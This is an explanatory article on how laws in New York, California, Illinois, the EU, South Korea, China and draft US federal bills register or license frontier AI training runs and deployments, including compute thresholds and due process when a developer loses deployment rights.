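# Registration and licensing of frontier AI training runs, and due process when a developer loses the right to deploy

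## What do registration, licensing and loss of deployment rights mean?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make them through training runs, which are long computations on thousands of specialised chips that produce a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from data. Governments have begun to ask who carries out these runs and whether the public should have access to the resulting models. Some laws require a developer only to register, which means telling an authority who it is and what it trains or offers, without waiting for approval. Some proposals would instead require a licence, a permission that the authority can refuse, limit or withdraw.

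Both kinds of rule affect a developer's deployment rights, meaning its legal freedom to offer a model to users. A developer has this freedom by default unless a licensing law requires it to get official permission. A government that takes the freedom away may prevent a catastrophe, but it may also suddenly end a company's main source of income.

### History of the proposal

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave the idea its present shape in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed three building blocks: processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and mechanisms to ensure compliance. The group included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics. They distinguished a licence to deploy from a licence to develop, listed revocation among the possible sanctions, and thought licensing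 was justified only for the highest-risk activities. They also warned that regulation can entrench the companies already in the market.

### Three points at which law can intervene

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) gave an early account of the stages of AI development that the law could regulate. A developer first assembles chips, buying them or renting them from a cloud company. It then trains the model, which starts as random numbers and gains its abilities by processing data. Finally it deploys the model, through a website or interface that it controls or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

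Smith used Microsoft and OpenAI to show how a licence at every stage might work. Microsoft would need approval for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A legislature could instead create a single licence that a developer obtains before training and keeps by meeting conditions throughout. Or it could license only the release, and make that licence depend on how safely the developer had trained the model. This last design is riskier for developers than it looks, because a developer could pay for an entire run and learn afterwards that it had broken a condition.

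Rules that cover only deployment come too late for some dangers. Smith points out that thieves can steal a model from a badly secured data centre before anyone releases it. Anderljung and colleagues add that developers use models internally and let paid testers try them well before a public launch. Whether such use counts as deployment depends on the wording of the statute. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill before the U.S. Congress introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system outside the developer's custody. Under that definition, a company whose own engineers used an unreleased model would not have deployed it.

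Regulating at the training stage is also more practical, because far fewer places can train a frontier model than can run one. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. But controls on chips can restrict careful developers along with careless ones. For example, a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt all construction or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*).

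### Why laws count computation

Legislators rarely name the companies they want to cover. Most frontier AI proposals use a compute threshold instead, an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Take an imaginary developer, Larch, with 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Over 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, Larch would perform

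100,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (2.6 × 10^6) ≈ 10^26 operations.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses that threshold. So did President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which was the first working example of such a rule and which President Trump later revoked. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Larch would pass the EU threshold on the third day.

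Larch can calculate the computation a training run will use before it starts, which is a major advantage of a compute threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists others: computation is essential to training, objective, verifiable afterwards, and so expensive at this scale that a threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies. Computation also roughly tracks capability. Performance on standard tests tends to rise with training computation, which is why Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows these trends, treats it as a useful proxy.

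No agreed standard exists for measuring training compute, and most estimates include only the final pre-training run, the main stage in which a model learns from broad data. The EU also counts fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the production of synthetic data, so the same model can be above a threshold by one count and below it by another. Thresholds also differ in legal effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that 10^26 was the only test for general-purpose models in the executive order's interim definition. In the EU, a model below 10^25 can still qualify, because the European Commission may designate one with equivalent capabilities or impact.

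The main weakness is that computation measures the size of a training run, not the danger of the resulting model. It is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and small models are catching up with larger ones. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, collected test results for more than 5,000 openly available language models and found that the model size needed to reach a given mid-range score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated the computing power needed for disinformation campaigns, voice-cloning fraud and similar schemes. Ten older data-centre chips would exceed the upper estimate for every scheme in the study. These estimates assume that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for such schemes, which Puri concedes nobody has fully shown. A model's size is also a different quantity from the computation used to train it.

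*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) measures training computation directly. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 86% on a mathematics test, against 85.7% for a 235-billion-parameter model whose training took nearly 60,000 times as much computation. The comparison favors the small model because it was distilled, meaning that it learned from the outputs of a stronger model, which had to be trained first. A computation threshold might well cover the stronger model, but it would miss the distilled one.

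Two further trends make any fixed computation threshold less effective. First, developers can use more computation when running a model, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that, with enough of this extra computation, an ability that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24, and finds that existing thresholds don't address this. Second, algorithms are improving. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, an ability that needs 10^26 operations now would need between about 3 × 10^25 and less than 2 × 10^24 after a year, and the lower figure is below even the European threshold.

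In 2024, after vetoing a bill that relied on a compute threshold, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked whether law should count computations or evaluate a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that without thresholds, regulation would fall on start-ups as well. Lowering the threshold would not obviously help, because Puri found that ordinary work such as protein modelling and call-centre transcription used more computation than the harmful campaigns did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that thresholds centre on what regulators can measure, and *Training Compute Thresholds* defends them only as an initial filter, to be followed by closer scrutiny. That seems the right use for them, because a threshold triggered by mistake does little harm if the developer only has to fill in a form, but a great deal if the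 result is a ban.

### From registration to prohibition

Suppose Larch has one finished model ready for release and plans a new training run above the threshold. The regime determines what Larch may do the day after it files what the law requires.

| Regime | What Larch files | Start the new run on Tuesday? | Release the finished model on Tuesday? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Its identity and what it trains or offers | Yes | Yes |
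| Reporting | Safety plans, and later any serious incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory testing | Code, data or weights, on request | Yes | Yes, if it has joined the tests and supplied what the government asked for |
| Licence to deploy | Evidence that the model meets safety standards | Yes | No, not before approval |
| Licences to train and deploy | A training plan as well | No, not before approval | No, not before approval |
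| Prohibition | Nothing, since no filing would help | No | Only if the ban spares existing models |

American law is now near the top of the table. New York requires filings from large frontier developers, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. An official who dislikes Larch's filing under such a law needs another legal power to stop the release.

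The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would go further by barring deployment by any developer above 10^26 operations that stayed out of a federal testing programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day. It sets no pass mark, so Larch could receive an alarming report on its model and still release the model the same afternoon. The federal government has also worked on a nominally voluntary pre-release review, though in July Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted doubts about whether developers could decline.

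Some draft bills leave developers free to release models but allow a model to be stopped in an emergency. Senate negotiators want the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft, under which a judge could halt a model only for an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). The high threshold suits developers, including Anthropic, which would be subject to the law, and it also limits what a hostile official could do to any of them.

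A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a true licensing system. It would pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could also revise the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology changed. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, calls the result effectively a permitting process. In September, under a Republican Congress, Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass. By November, with Democrats about to take control, Wilkins saw it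 gaining support, though moderates had not yet committed.

The same bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also prohibits some systems, which it defines by what they can do, such as matching human cognition across a broad range of tasks. Barnett instead describes a ban under which states would prohibit all training above a computation threshold but let people keep using existing models. International schemes often mix approaches. Of the eight compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), four include official approval before training and two include licences for developers or users.

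### How a developer can lose the right to deploy

In a refusal, the authority turns down Larch's application, so Larch never holds a licence. Expiry requires no decision, so a two-year licence ends on its last day unless the authority renews it. Suspension is a temporary loss of the licence, often while officials investigate or the developer repairs a fault, and revocation is a permanent loss.

A recall applies to models that are already deployed. If Larch runs its model on its own servers, it can comply by switching off access. If it has published the weights, it can stop distributing them but cannot retrieve copies that others have downloaded. The weights of leading open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, so anyone with a large disk can keep them.

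Forfeiture is the loss of a right as the legal consequence of an act or omission. For example, a statute might provide that a developer loses the right to deploy if it fails to register by a certain date. If the statute does not allow for explanations, a company that missed the date through a clerical error loses the same right as one that hid a training run.

A government can also act without a licensing system, by issuing an order to a single company. The US Commerce Department, for example, can send a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that named exports now need a licence. The export order of June 2026 showed how quickly such powers can cut off access to a model.

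Whether a regime is called registration or licensing doesn't reliably show how much a developer could lose under it. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, which can revoke a company's registration and so effectively end public trading in its stock. A register of AI developers would work like a licensing system if the authority could remove a company from it and the law allowed only registered companies to deploy.

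### Two questions about due process

In the United States, the constitutional rule of procedural due process requires government to follow fair procedures before it takes life, liberty or property. A court reviewing a loss of deployment rights first asks whether the developer has a protected interest, meaning a liberty or property interest sufficient to trigger this requirement. For Larch, the answer may depend on whether it already holds a licence, has only applied for one, or operates where the law requires none.

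If there is a protected interest, the court asks what procedure is due. Larch will want to know the accusation, see the evidence and have someone impartial decide. Timing may matter most to a company with customers. A pre-deprivation hearing would let Larch answer, orally or in writing, before the loss takes effect; without one, it must withdraw the model first and argue afterwards. If a developer has no protected interest, the court does not reach this question, even if the decision against the developer was hasty or mistaken.

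## What must frontier developers register today?

From 1 January 2027, section 1428 of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with the state. Whether this amounts to registration or a licence depends on what officials can do with the filing.

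### New York's disclosure statement

New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

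A company must file if it meets two conditions. It must have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started a run that it intends to take that far, and its revenues, including those of its affiliates, must have exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) count towards the total. Larch would gain little by stopping its 30-day run after 28 days, at about 0.97 × 10^26 operations, because one more day of fine-tuning on the same chips would bring the total above 10^26.

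A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model seems to be outside the duty, because the bill text published by the New York State Senate defines a frontier developer as a person who has itself used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computation. The Act also exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research and the state's Empire AI research consortium.

It is safest for Larch to file before the first day of the run, because the definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated" training. The law counts the computation a developer intends to use, so Larch would have a weak case for waiting until the run passes the threshold on the grounds that a frontier model is one that "was trained" above it. Larch has a better argument based on location. The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it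 doesn't specify whether a run in Texas counts if the developer serves New Yorkers with an older model. In practice, Larch has to file anyway because of the older model.

The form itself is short. As the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out, it must give:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- its principal address and each office in New York
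- its significant owners
- three people whom officials can contact.

A privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or held one in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, so Larch would list nobody if it were publicly traded and had no owner that large. The section doesn't require developers to report the size of a training run, its date or any safety test. Developers must also pay a share of the scheme's running costs.

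The statement lasts two years, but Larch must renew it sooner if ownership of the model changes hands or if anything material in the statement changes. The section sets no deadline for this early renewal. If an investor buys 6% of Larch and the old statement stops being "current" at that moment, Larch is operating unlawfully until it files a new one, even if it files promptly. The new state office that runs the scheme can make rules, and a short grace period would be a sensible first rule.

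The office also has no stated duty to return a defective statement and give the developer time to correct it. A developer that files false information faces a penalty of $1,000 for each day it leaves the error uncorrected, and the section doesn't distinguish deliberate falsehoods from mistakes. By contrast, the Act's ban on misleading public statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

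A developer that never files faces the same daily penalty and must pay the assessments it owes. The office can impose these only after notice and a hearing. The attorney general can sue separately for larger sums if a developer fails to transmit a required document, which appears to include a disclosure statement.

The Act gives the office no power to refuse, suspend or revoke a filing. Larch can file, pay and carry on the same day, so this is registration rather than licensing. But the Act prohibits running models without a statement, so the scheme could start to work like a licence in two ways. First, the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so officials could declare a filing incomplete and leave the developer without a statement. Second, the Act preserves remedies under other laws, including section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which allows the attorney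 general to ask a court to stop a business that repeatedly acts illegally. A judge might use it against a company that kept running models without a statement. No court has yet had the chance to decide either point.

New York is still setting up the offices that will administer and enforce the RAISE Act. DIGIT, the office within the Department of Financial Services that runs the registration portal, made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened the portal on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced an enforcement unit, which was still recruiting (both dates are from EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies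 that must register. The law doesn't name any companies, and the portal is behind a login (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, which will show which developers think the law applies to them.

A proposed second version of New York's RAISE Act would require independent audits and might limit the computing resources companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Such a limit would be much closer to a licence to train than anything in the present law.

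### What the states learn about the models

New York learns about the models through the Act's other duties, most of which follow California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

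A framework is a large developer's published account of how it manages catastrophic risk. Both laws set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles risks from using its models internally. The developer must then follow the framework, which gives the laws some force even though each company writes its own.

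Each transparency report covers a particular model. Every frontier developer, including one below the revenue threshold, must publish the report before or when it deploys the model. A small developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can include all this in the system card it would probably publish anyway. Larch would break the law if it released a model without a report, but it doesn't need anyone to approve the report before release.

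Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the Office of Emergency Services, while New York requires DIGIT to agree to the change. Laws that apply only to deployment don't cover internal use, and these summaries partly fill that gap.

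Serious incidents have the shortest deadlines. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report one, starting when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the incident has happened. If Larch learned on a Monday morning that it had lost control of a model and somebody had been hurt, it would have until Thursday morning to tell the state. California allows 15 days from discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

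In New York these reports are exempt from the public records law. From 2028 the office will publish anonymised totals, so the public will know which companies have registered but not which of them had accidents. Other states may see more of the reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators to share them securely between states.

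California has no counterpart to section 1428. Its SB 53 requires developers to publish and report information but not to register, and they can begin a training run without telling the state. Officials probably couldn't turn SB 53 into a licensing law without new legislation.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, the same day as New York's law. AEI describes it as having the same basis as California's and New York's laws, but it also requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors will then check claims for which California and New York rely mostly on the developer's word. An audit that only produces a report lets the developer decide whether to deploy, but audits can be the first step towards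 licensing if a legislature later requires companies to pass one before deploying.

### The federal order of 2023, and preemption

The federal government asked for this information before the states did. In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

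Under the order, companies did not need permission to train, but they had to report much more about the training run than New York's form requires. They had to describe their training activities and how they protected them, say who owned and held the model weights, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, but it was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

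In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly and require notice of any qualifying activity planned for the next six months, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the duty to report. Supporters of registration turned to state legislatures partly because an executive order can be withdrawn so quickly.

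The state laws have a different weakness, which is that Congress can preempt them, or displace them with a federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not repeal any of those laws, since a president cannot cancel a state statute alone.

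The Great American AI Act is still a draft. Unless Congress enacts it, it creates no federal duty to register and displaces no state law, so a developer that skipped New York's deadline in the hope of preemption would be taking an unwise risk. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that the state office can approve federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting if they are at least substantially equivalent to New York's own. A developer that relies on the federal rules must still send the state a copy of each report. This provision doesn't cover the disclosure statement.

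### The European Union's notification

The EU's AI Act requires notice of individual models, whereas New York requires companies to identify themselves. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model exceeds 10^25 training operations, the threshold for presumed systemic risk, regardless of the provider's revenue. The provider must give notice without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

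The second of those dates usually matters more, because developers plan large runs in advance. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a provider should estimate the computation before the main training run begins. Suppose Larch decides on 1 March to start a run of 10^26 operations on 10 March. Its notice is due by 15 March, when the run is five days old and has already crossed the EU threshold. Larch doesn't have to pause the run while it prepares the notice or the Commission reads it.

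The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. A provider can also use it to argue that the model is not dangerous enough for the category even though it meets the condition, under a procedure described in a later section. If a provider does not send a notice, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative. The Commission also keeps a public list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

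The EU and New York treat companies that adapt other developers' models differently. The EU guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if it uses more than about a third of the original training computation to make the change. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, that means more than about 2 × 10^25. Such a company could have to notify the European Commission but have nothing to file in New York.

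The classification also brings duties more demanding than notification. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the Union before it places the model on the market. These duties have applied since August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have two more years to comply. In August 2026 the Commission gained its enforcement powers, including the power to restrict or recall a model. The scheme is therefore more than record-keeping, but it isn't a licence, because a provider can release a model first and the Commission must find a reason to intervene.

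### South Korea's safety reports

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to systems that exceed a training computation threshold set by government decree, currently 10^26 operations, and meet further conditions on how advanced they are and how seriously they could affect people's lives and rights. The operator must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and run a process for handling safety incidents, then submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

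The operator reports to the minister on work it has already done, and the Act doesn't make release depend on the minister's approval. A separate duty is closer to registration in New York's sense. A foreign company with no address in Korea must appoint a domestic representative and report the appointment to the minister if it is big enough, for example if its service averages a million Korean users a day. This gives officials a contact, and it covers popular services whatever the size of the training run behind them.

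### China's filing system

China has the strictest of these schemes, though it calls the requirement a "filing" (*bei'an*). The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require public services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. Officials interpret that phrase broadly enough to cover ordinary chatbots. The measures have no compute threshold, so even a small model can need a filing if it serves the public. They expressly exclude organisations that develop generative AI, however large the model, without offering it to the public in mainland China.

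On paper, the algorithm filing looks like registration. The measures refer to the rules on recommendation algorithms, which give a provider 10 working days *after* launch to submit its name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. Officials then have 30 working days to record a complete filing or explain why they will not.

In practice, however, a generative AI provider applies to its provincial cyberspace office before launch, and the office may test the model before passing the file to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The 2024 technical standard for these assessments calls for at least 2,000 test questions, acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them, and a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. The model should also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought not to answer. Much of this concerns political content,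 which the other laws covered here do not regulate.

A provider whose filing fails must change the model and try again, and it cannot lawfully offer the service to the public until it passes, so the filing is in effect a licence to deploy. Such licences aren't especially rare. The Cyberspace Administration had recorded 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. A company that builds an application on a model that has already been through the process usually needs only a simpler local registration. These measures don't require a licence to train, so Larch could complete a training run of any size in China before dealing with the filing office.

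### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who files | What it files, and with whom | When | Can it go ahead without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Identity, offices, owners and contacts, with DIGIT | Before developing, deploying or operating in the state; every two years and on material changes | Yes, once it has filed and paid |
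| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million | Published framework and model reports; incident reports and internal-risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Model report by deployment; incidents within 15 days | Yes |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, incident reports and an independent audit | From January 2027; audits from 2028 | Yes, on AEI's description of the law |
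| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations | Evidence that the model meets the condition, with the European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting it or knowing that it will | Yes |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Operators of advanced, high-impact systems above 10^26 operations | Results of safety work, with the Minister of Science and ICT | After carrying out the work | Yes |
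| China, Interim Measures | Providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion | Security assessment, test results and algorithm details, with the cyberspace authorities | In practice, before public launch | It can train, but in practice cannot launch |

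## What would a licence to train or deploy require?

China requires approval before a company offers a chatbot to the public. No American statute requires such approval for frontier models, so the details of an American licence have to come from draft legislation. The fullest draft is the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which would require a permit before deployment. The Center for AI Policy (2025), a research and advocacy group in Washington, wrote it as a template for Congress. The group's 2024 version would have required permits for training too, and it sets out in more detail how an agency might decide an application.

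### The Responsible AI Act of 2025

The Act exempts narrow systems with limited uses and developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. If Larch rents its 100,000 chips for $2 an hour each, its 30-day run costs about $144 million. The run could exceed New York's threshold of 10^26 operations and still fall far below the Act's permit threshold. The gap between the two thresholds will widen as chips get cheaper, because $1 billion will buy more computation.

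A developer above the threshold would need an independent auditor to certify that its safeguards were enough to prevent a catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand further safeguards before it issued a permit. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, writes that the office could block a deployment if it found an audit unsatisfactory.

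Green-Lowe argues that a legal requirement would strengthen the auditors. Some developers already hire outside evaluators but usually let them test only a preview version of the model, often in a hurry. The evaluators have little bargaining power because the developer doesn't have to hire anyone. Under the Act, a developer above the $1 billion line could not launch without the certificate, so its auditor could insist on testing the finished model. An auditor that wants the developer's business again next year still has a reason to be lenient, and the government's own review is the main protection against that.

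The Act would also regulate hardware. The largest data centres would have to meet minimum security standards and check who their customers are, and wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. One purpose is to prepare for a pause in AI development, in case the government wants one. Green-Lowe doesn't advocate a pause, but he points out that the government has no list of the country's data centres and would need at least several months to hire experts and agree standards.

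In an emergency, the government could act at once against a system that was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control. Green-Lowe thinks that rules written in advance make both hesitation and overreaction less likely. The Act also provides compensation for innocent parties. If officials shut down one company's model because of a danger that turned out to come from a competitor's, the first company might recover some of its losses. The prospect of paying compensation gives officials a reason to check before they act, although it doesn't give the company a chance to correct the mistake beforehand.

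### How the 2024 draft would have decided an application

The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) relied much more on officials. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through it section by section in *RTFB*. The developer of a model trained with less than 10^24 operations had no duties at first. Larch would pass that threshold about seven hours into its run. Above it, a developer had to register its training plan and test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any specified benchmark, the developer had to stop training and report.

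Models of "high concern" needed separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. Each permit covered a particular cluster, model or group of users, so Larch would have to apply again if it substantially enlarged its cluster or opened the model to a very different set of customers. Developers of narrow tools, such as those for weather forecasting and fraud detection, could use a form of less than two pages.

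Three randomly selected officials, called AI judges, would decide each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. They could approve the application, attach conditions, ask for revisions or refuse. An applicant could take a refusal to an appeal board, which could consider the whole case afresh, and then to the courts.

The grounds for refusal were much less definite. The panel would score each application, but the agency would decide the scoring method and what counted as a pass. For a training permit, the panel would look at the computing budget, the abilities Larch expected the model to gain, and Larch's plan for stopping if the model developed differently. For deployment, it would consider whether the model behaved as intended, whether Larch could monitor it and shut it down, and how much the model might help someone build a biological weapon. A developer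 that published its weights would do badly on several of these points, since nobody can switch off downloaded copies. However, the draft barred officials from refusing such models automatically.

The panel would also score the applicant's resources and reputation. Mowshowitz, who supports most of the draft's aims, objects that officials could use these scores to deny a licence to a company they disliked. This is a serious defect because Larch can fix a weak safeguard and reapply, but it can't easily answer a low score for reputation.

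Mowshowitz also thinks the appeals favour the wrong side, because the draft gives developers several attempts at approval when the worst mistake would be to release a dangerous model. But if Larch keeps its model off the market until the board decides, an appeal adds risk to the public only if the board overturns a correct refusal. Without an appeal, nobody would correct a panel that misread the evidence.

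Under the draft's emergency powers, the president could declare an emergency for up to a year and suspend permits, seize model weights or halt development generally. The president would need Congress's approval to continue the emergency beyond a year. In a letter answering a critic of the draft, Green-Lowe wrote that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval.

According to Green-Lowe, the Center for AI Policy rewrote the draft in 2025 to appeal more to Republicans, relying more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) still described the new version as something like the minimum needed for "a reasonable shot at survival". Green-Lowe reports that congressional staff stopped listening when he raised a ban on superintelligence but were interested in compulsory audits.

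### Other designs

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would license more companies. ControlAI campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and its proposal has three kinds of licence:

- a training licence for runs above 10^25 operations, which requires a plan for managing risks and shutting the system down
- a compute licence for cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second
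- an application licence for companies that build products on a licensed model, which must declare their purpose and sector.

The compute threshold is low enough that about 250 of Larch's chips would reach it, and a cluster of that size would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. The threshold would therefore cover many facilities that could not carry out a licensable training run alone, although several of them might do so together. The application licence would apply even more widely, since a small firm that used Larch's model to summarise medical records would need one. To reduce the burden, ControlAI proposes automatic approval for products similar to those already licensed.

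ControlAI would also ban some abilities outright, including surpassing human intelligence in general tasks and improving other AI systems, even in models below the thresholds. A board of experts could order dangerous models to be shut down. The regulator would have commissioners from both parties serving staggered terms, to limit political control.

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) bases its proposal on how the Federal Aviation Administration approves new aircraft designs. Under this proposal, a company could not sell a model, or in some cases develop one, until experiments on it had satisfied the regulator that it was safe. This suits deployment better than training, because when Larch applies to start a run, there is no finished model to test. The regulator has to judge the plan and whatever smaller models Larch has already built. Anthropic has also proposed an aviation-style testing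 regime, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would license auditors rather than developers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), very large developers would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation and give it unredacted records at any time. The organisation would assess the developer every six months, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then consider an emergency order. Larch could release its model without a permit, but the Secretary might stop it after a referral from its auditor.

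### The voluntary federal review

While Congress considered these bills, President Trump set up a separate executive branch review by signing Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. The agencies then had to design a framework through which a developer could ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to be "covered". The developer could give the government up to 30 days of access before release and help choose the "trusted partners", organisations that get early access to the model.

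The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the benchmark is classified, so Larch can't run it on its own model and has to ask the government whether the model is covered.

The first prominent case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI told the government about its launch plans and the model's capabilities, and the government asked it not to release the model to everyone at once. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government towards a general release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. This account comes from the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

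In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework, completing the last task in the order, but declined to publish it. People outside the government therefore still had no published criteria for covering a model, grounds for extending a review or route of appeal. About 100 organisations had early access by then, but De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, found no published rules for choosing them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that month that the administration was regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria.

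### Is the review a licence in practice?

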